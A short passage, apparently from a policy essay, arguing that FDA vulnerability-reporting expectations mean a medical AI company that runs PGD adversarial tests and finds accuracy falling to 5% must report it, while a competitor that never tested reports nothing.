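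Testing can also create work for the company. The FDA recommends that applicants list every known vulnerability, explain how they found it, assess its risk and describe the controls. A fall to 5% under PGD would arguably belong on that list. A competitor that never ran PGD would have no such result to report, even if its model were just as fragile.
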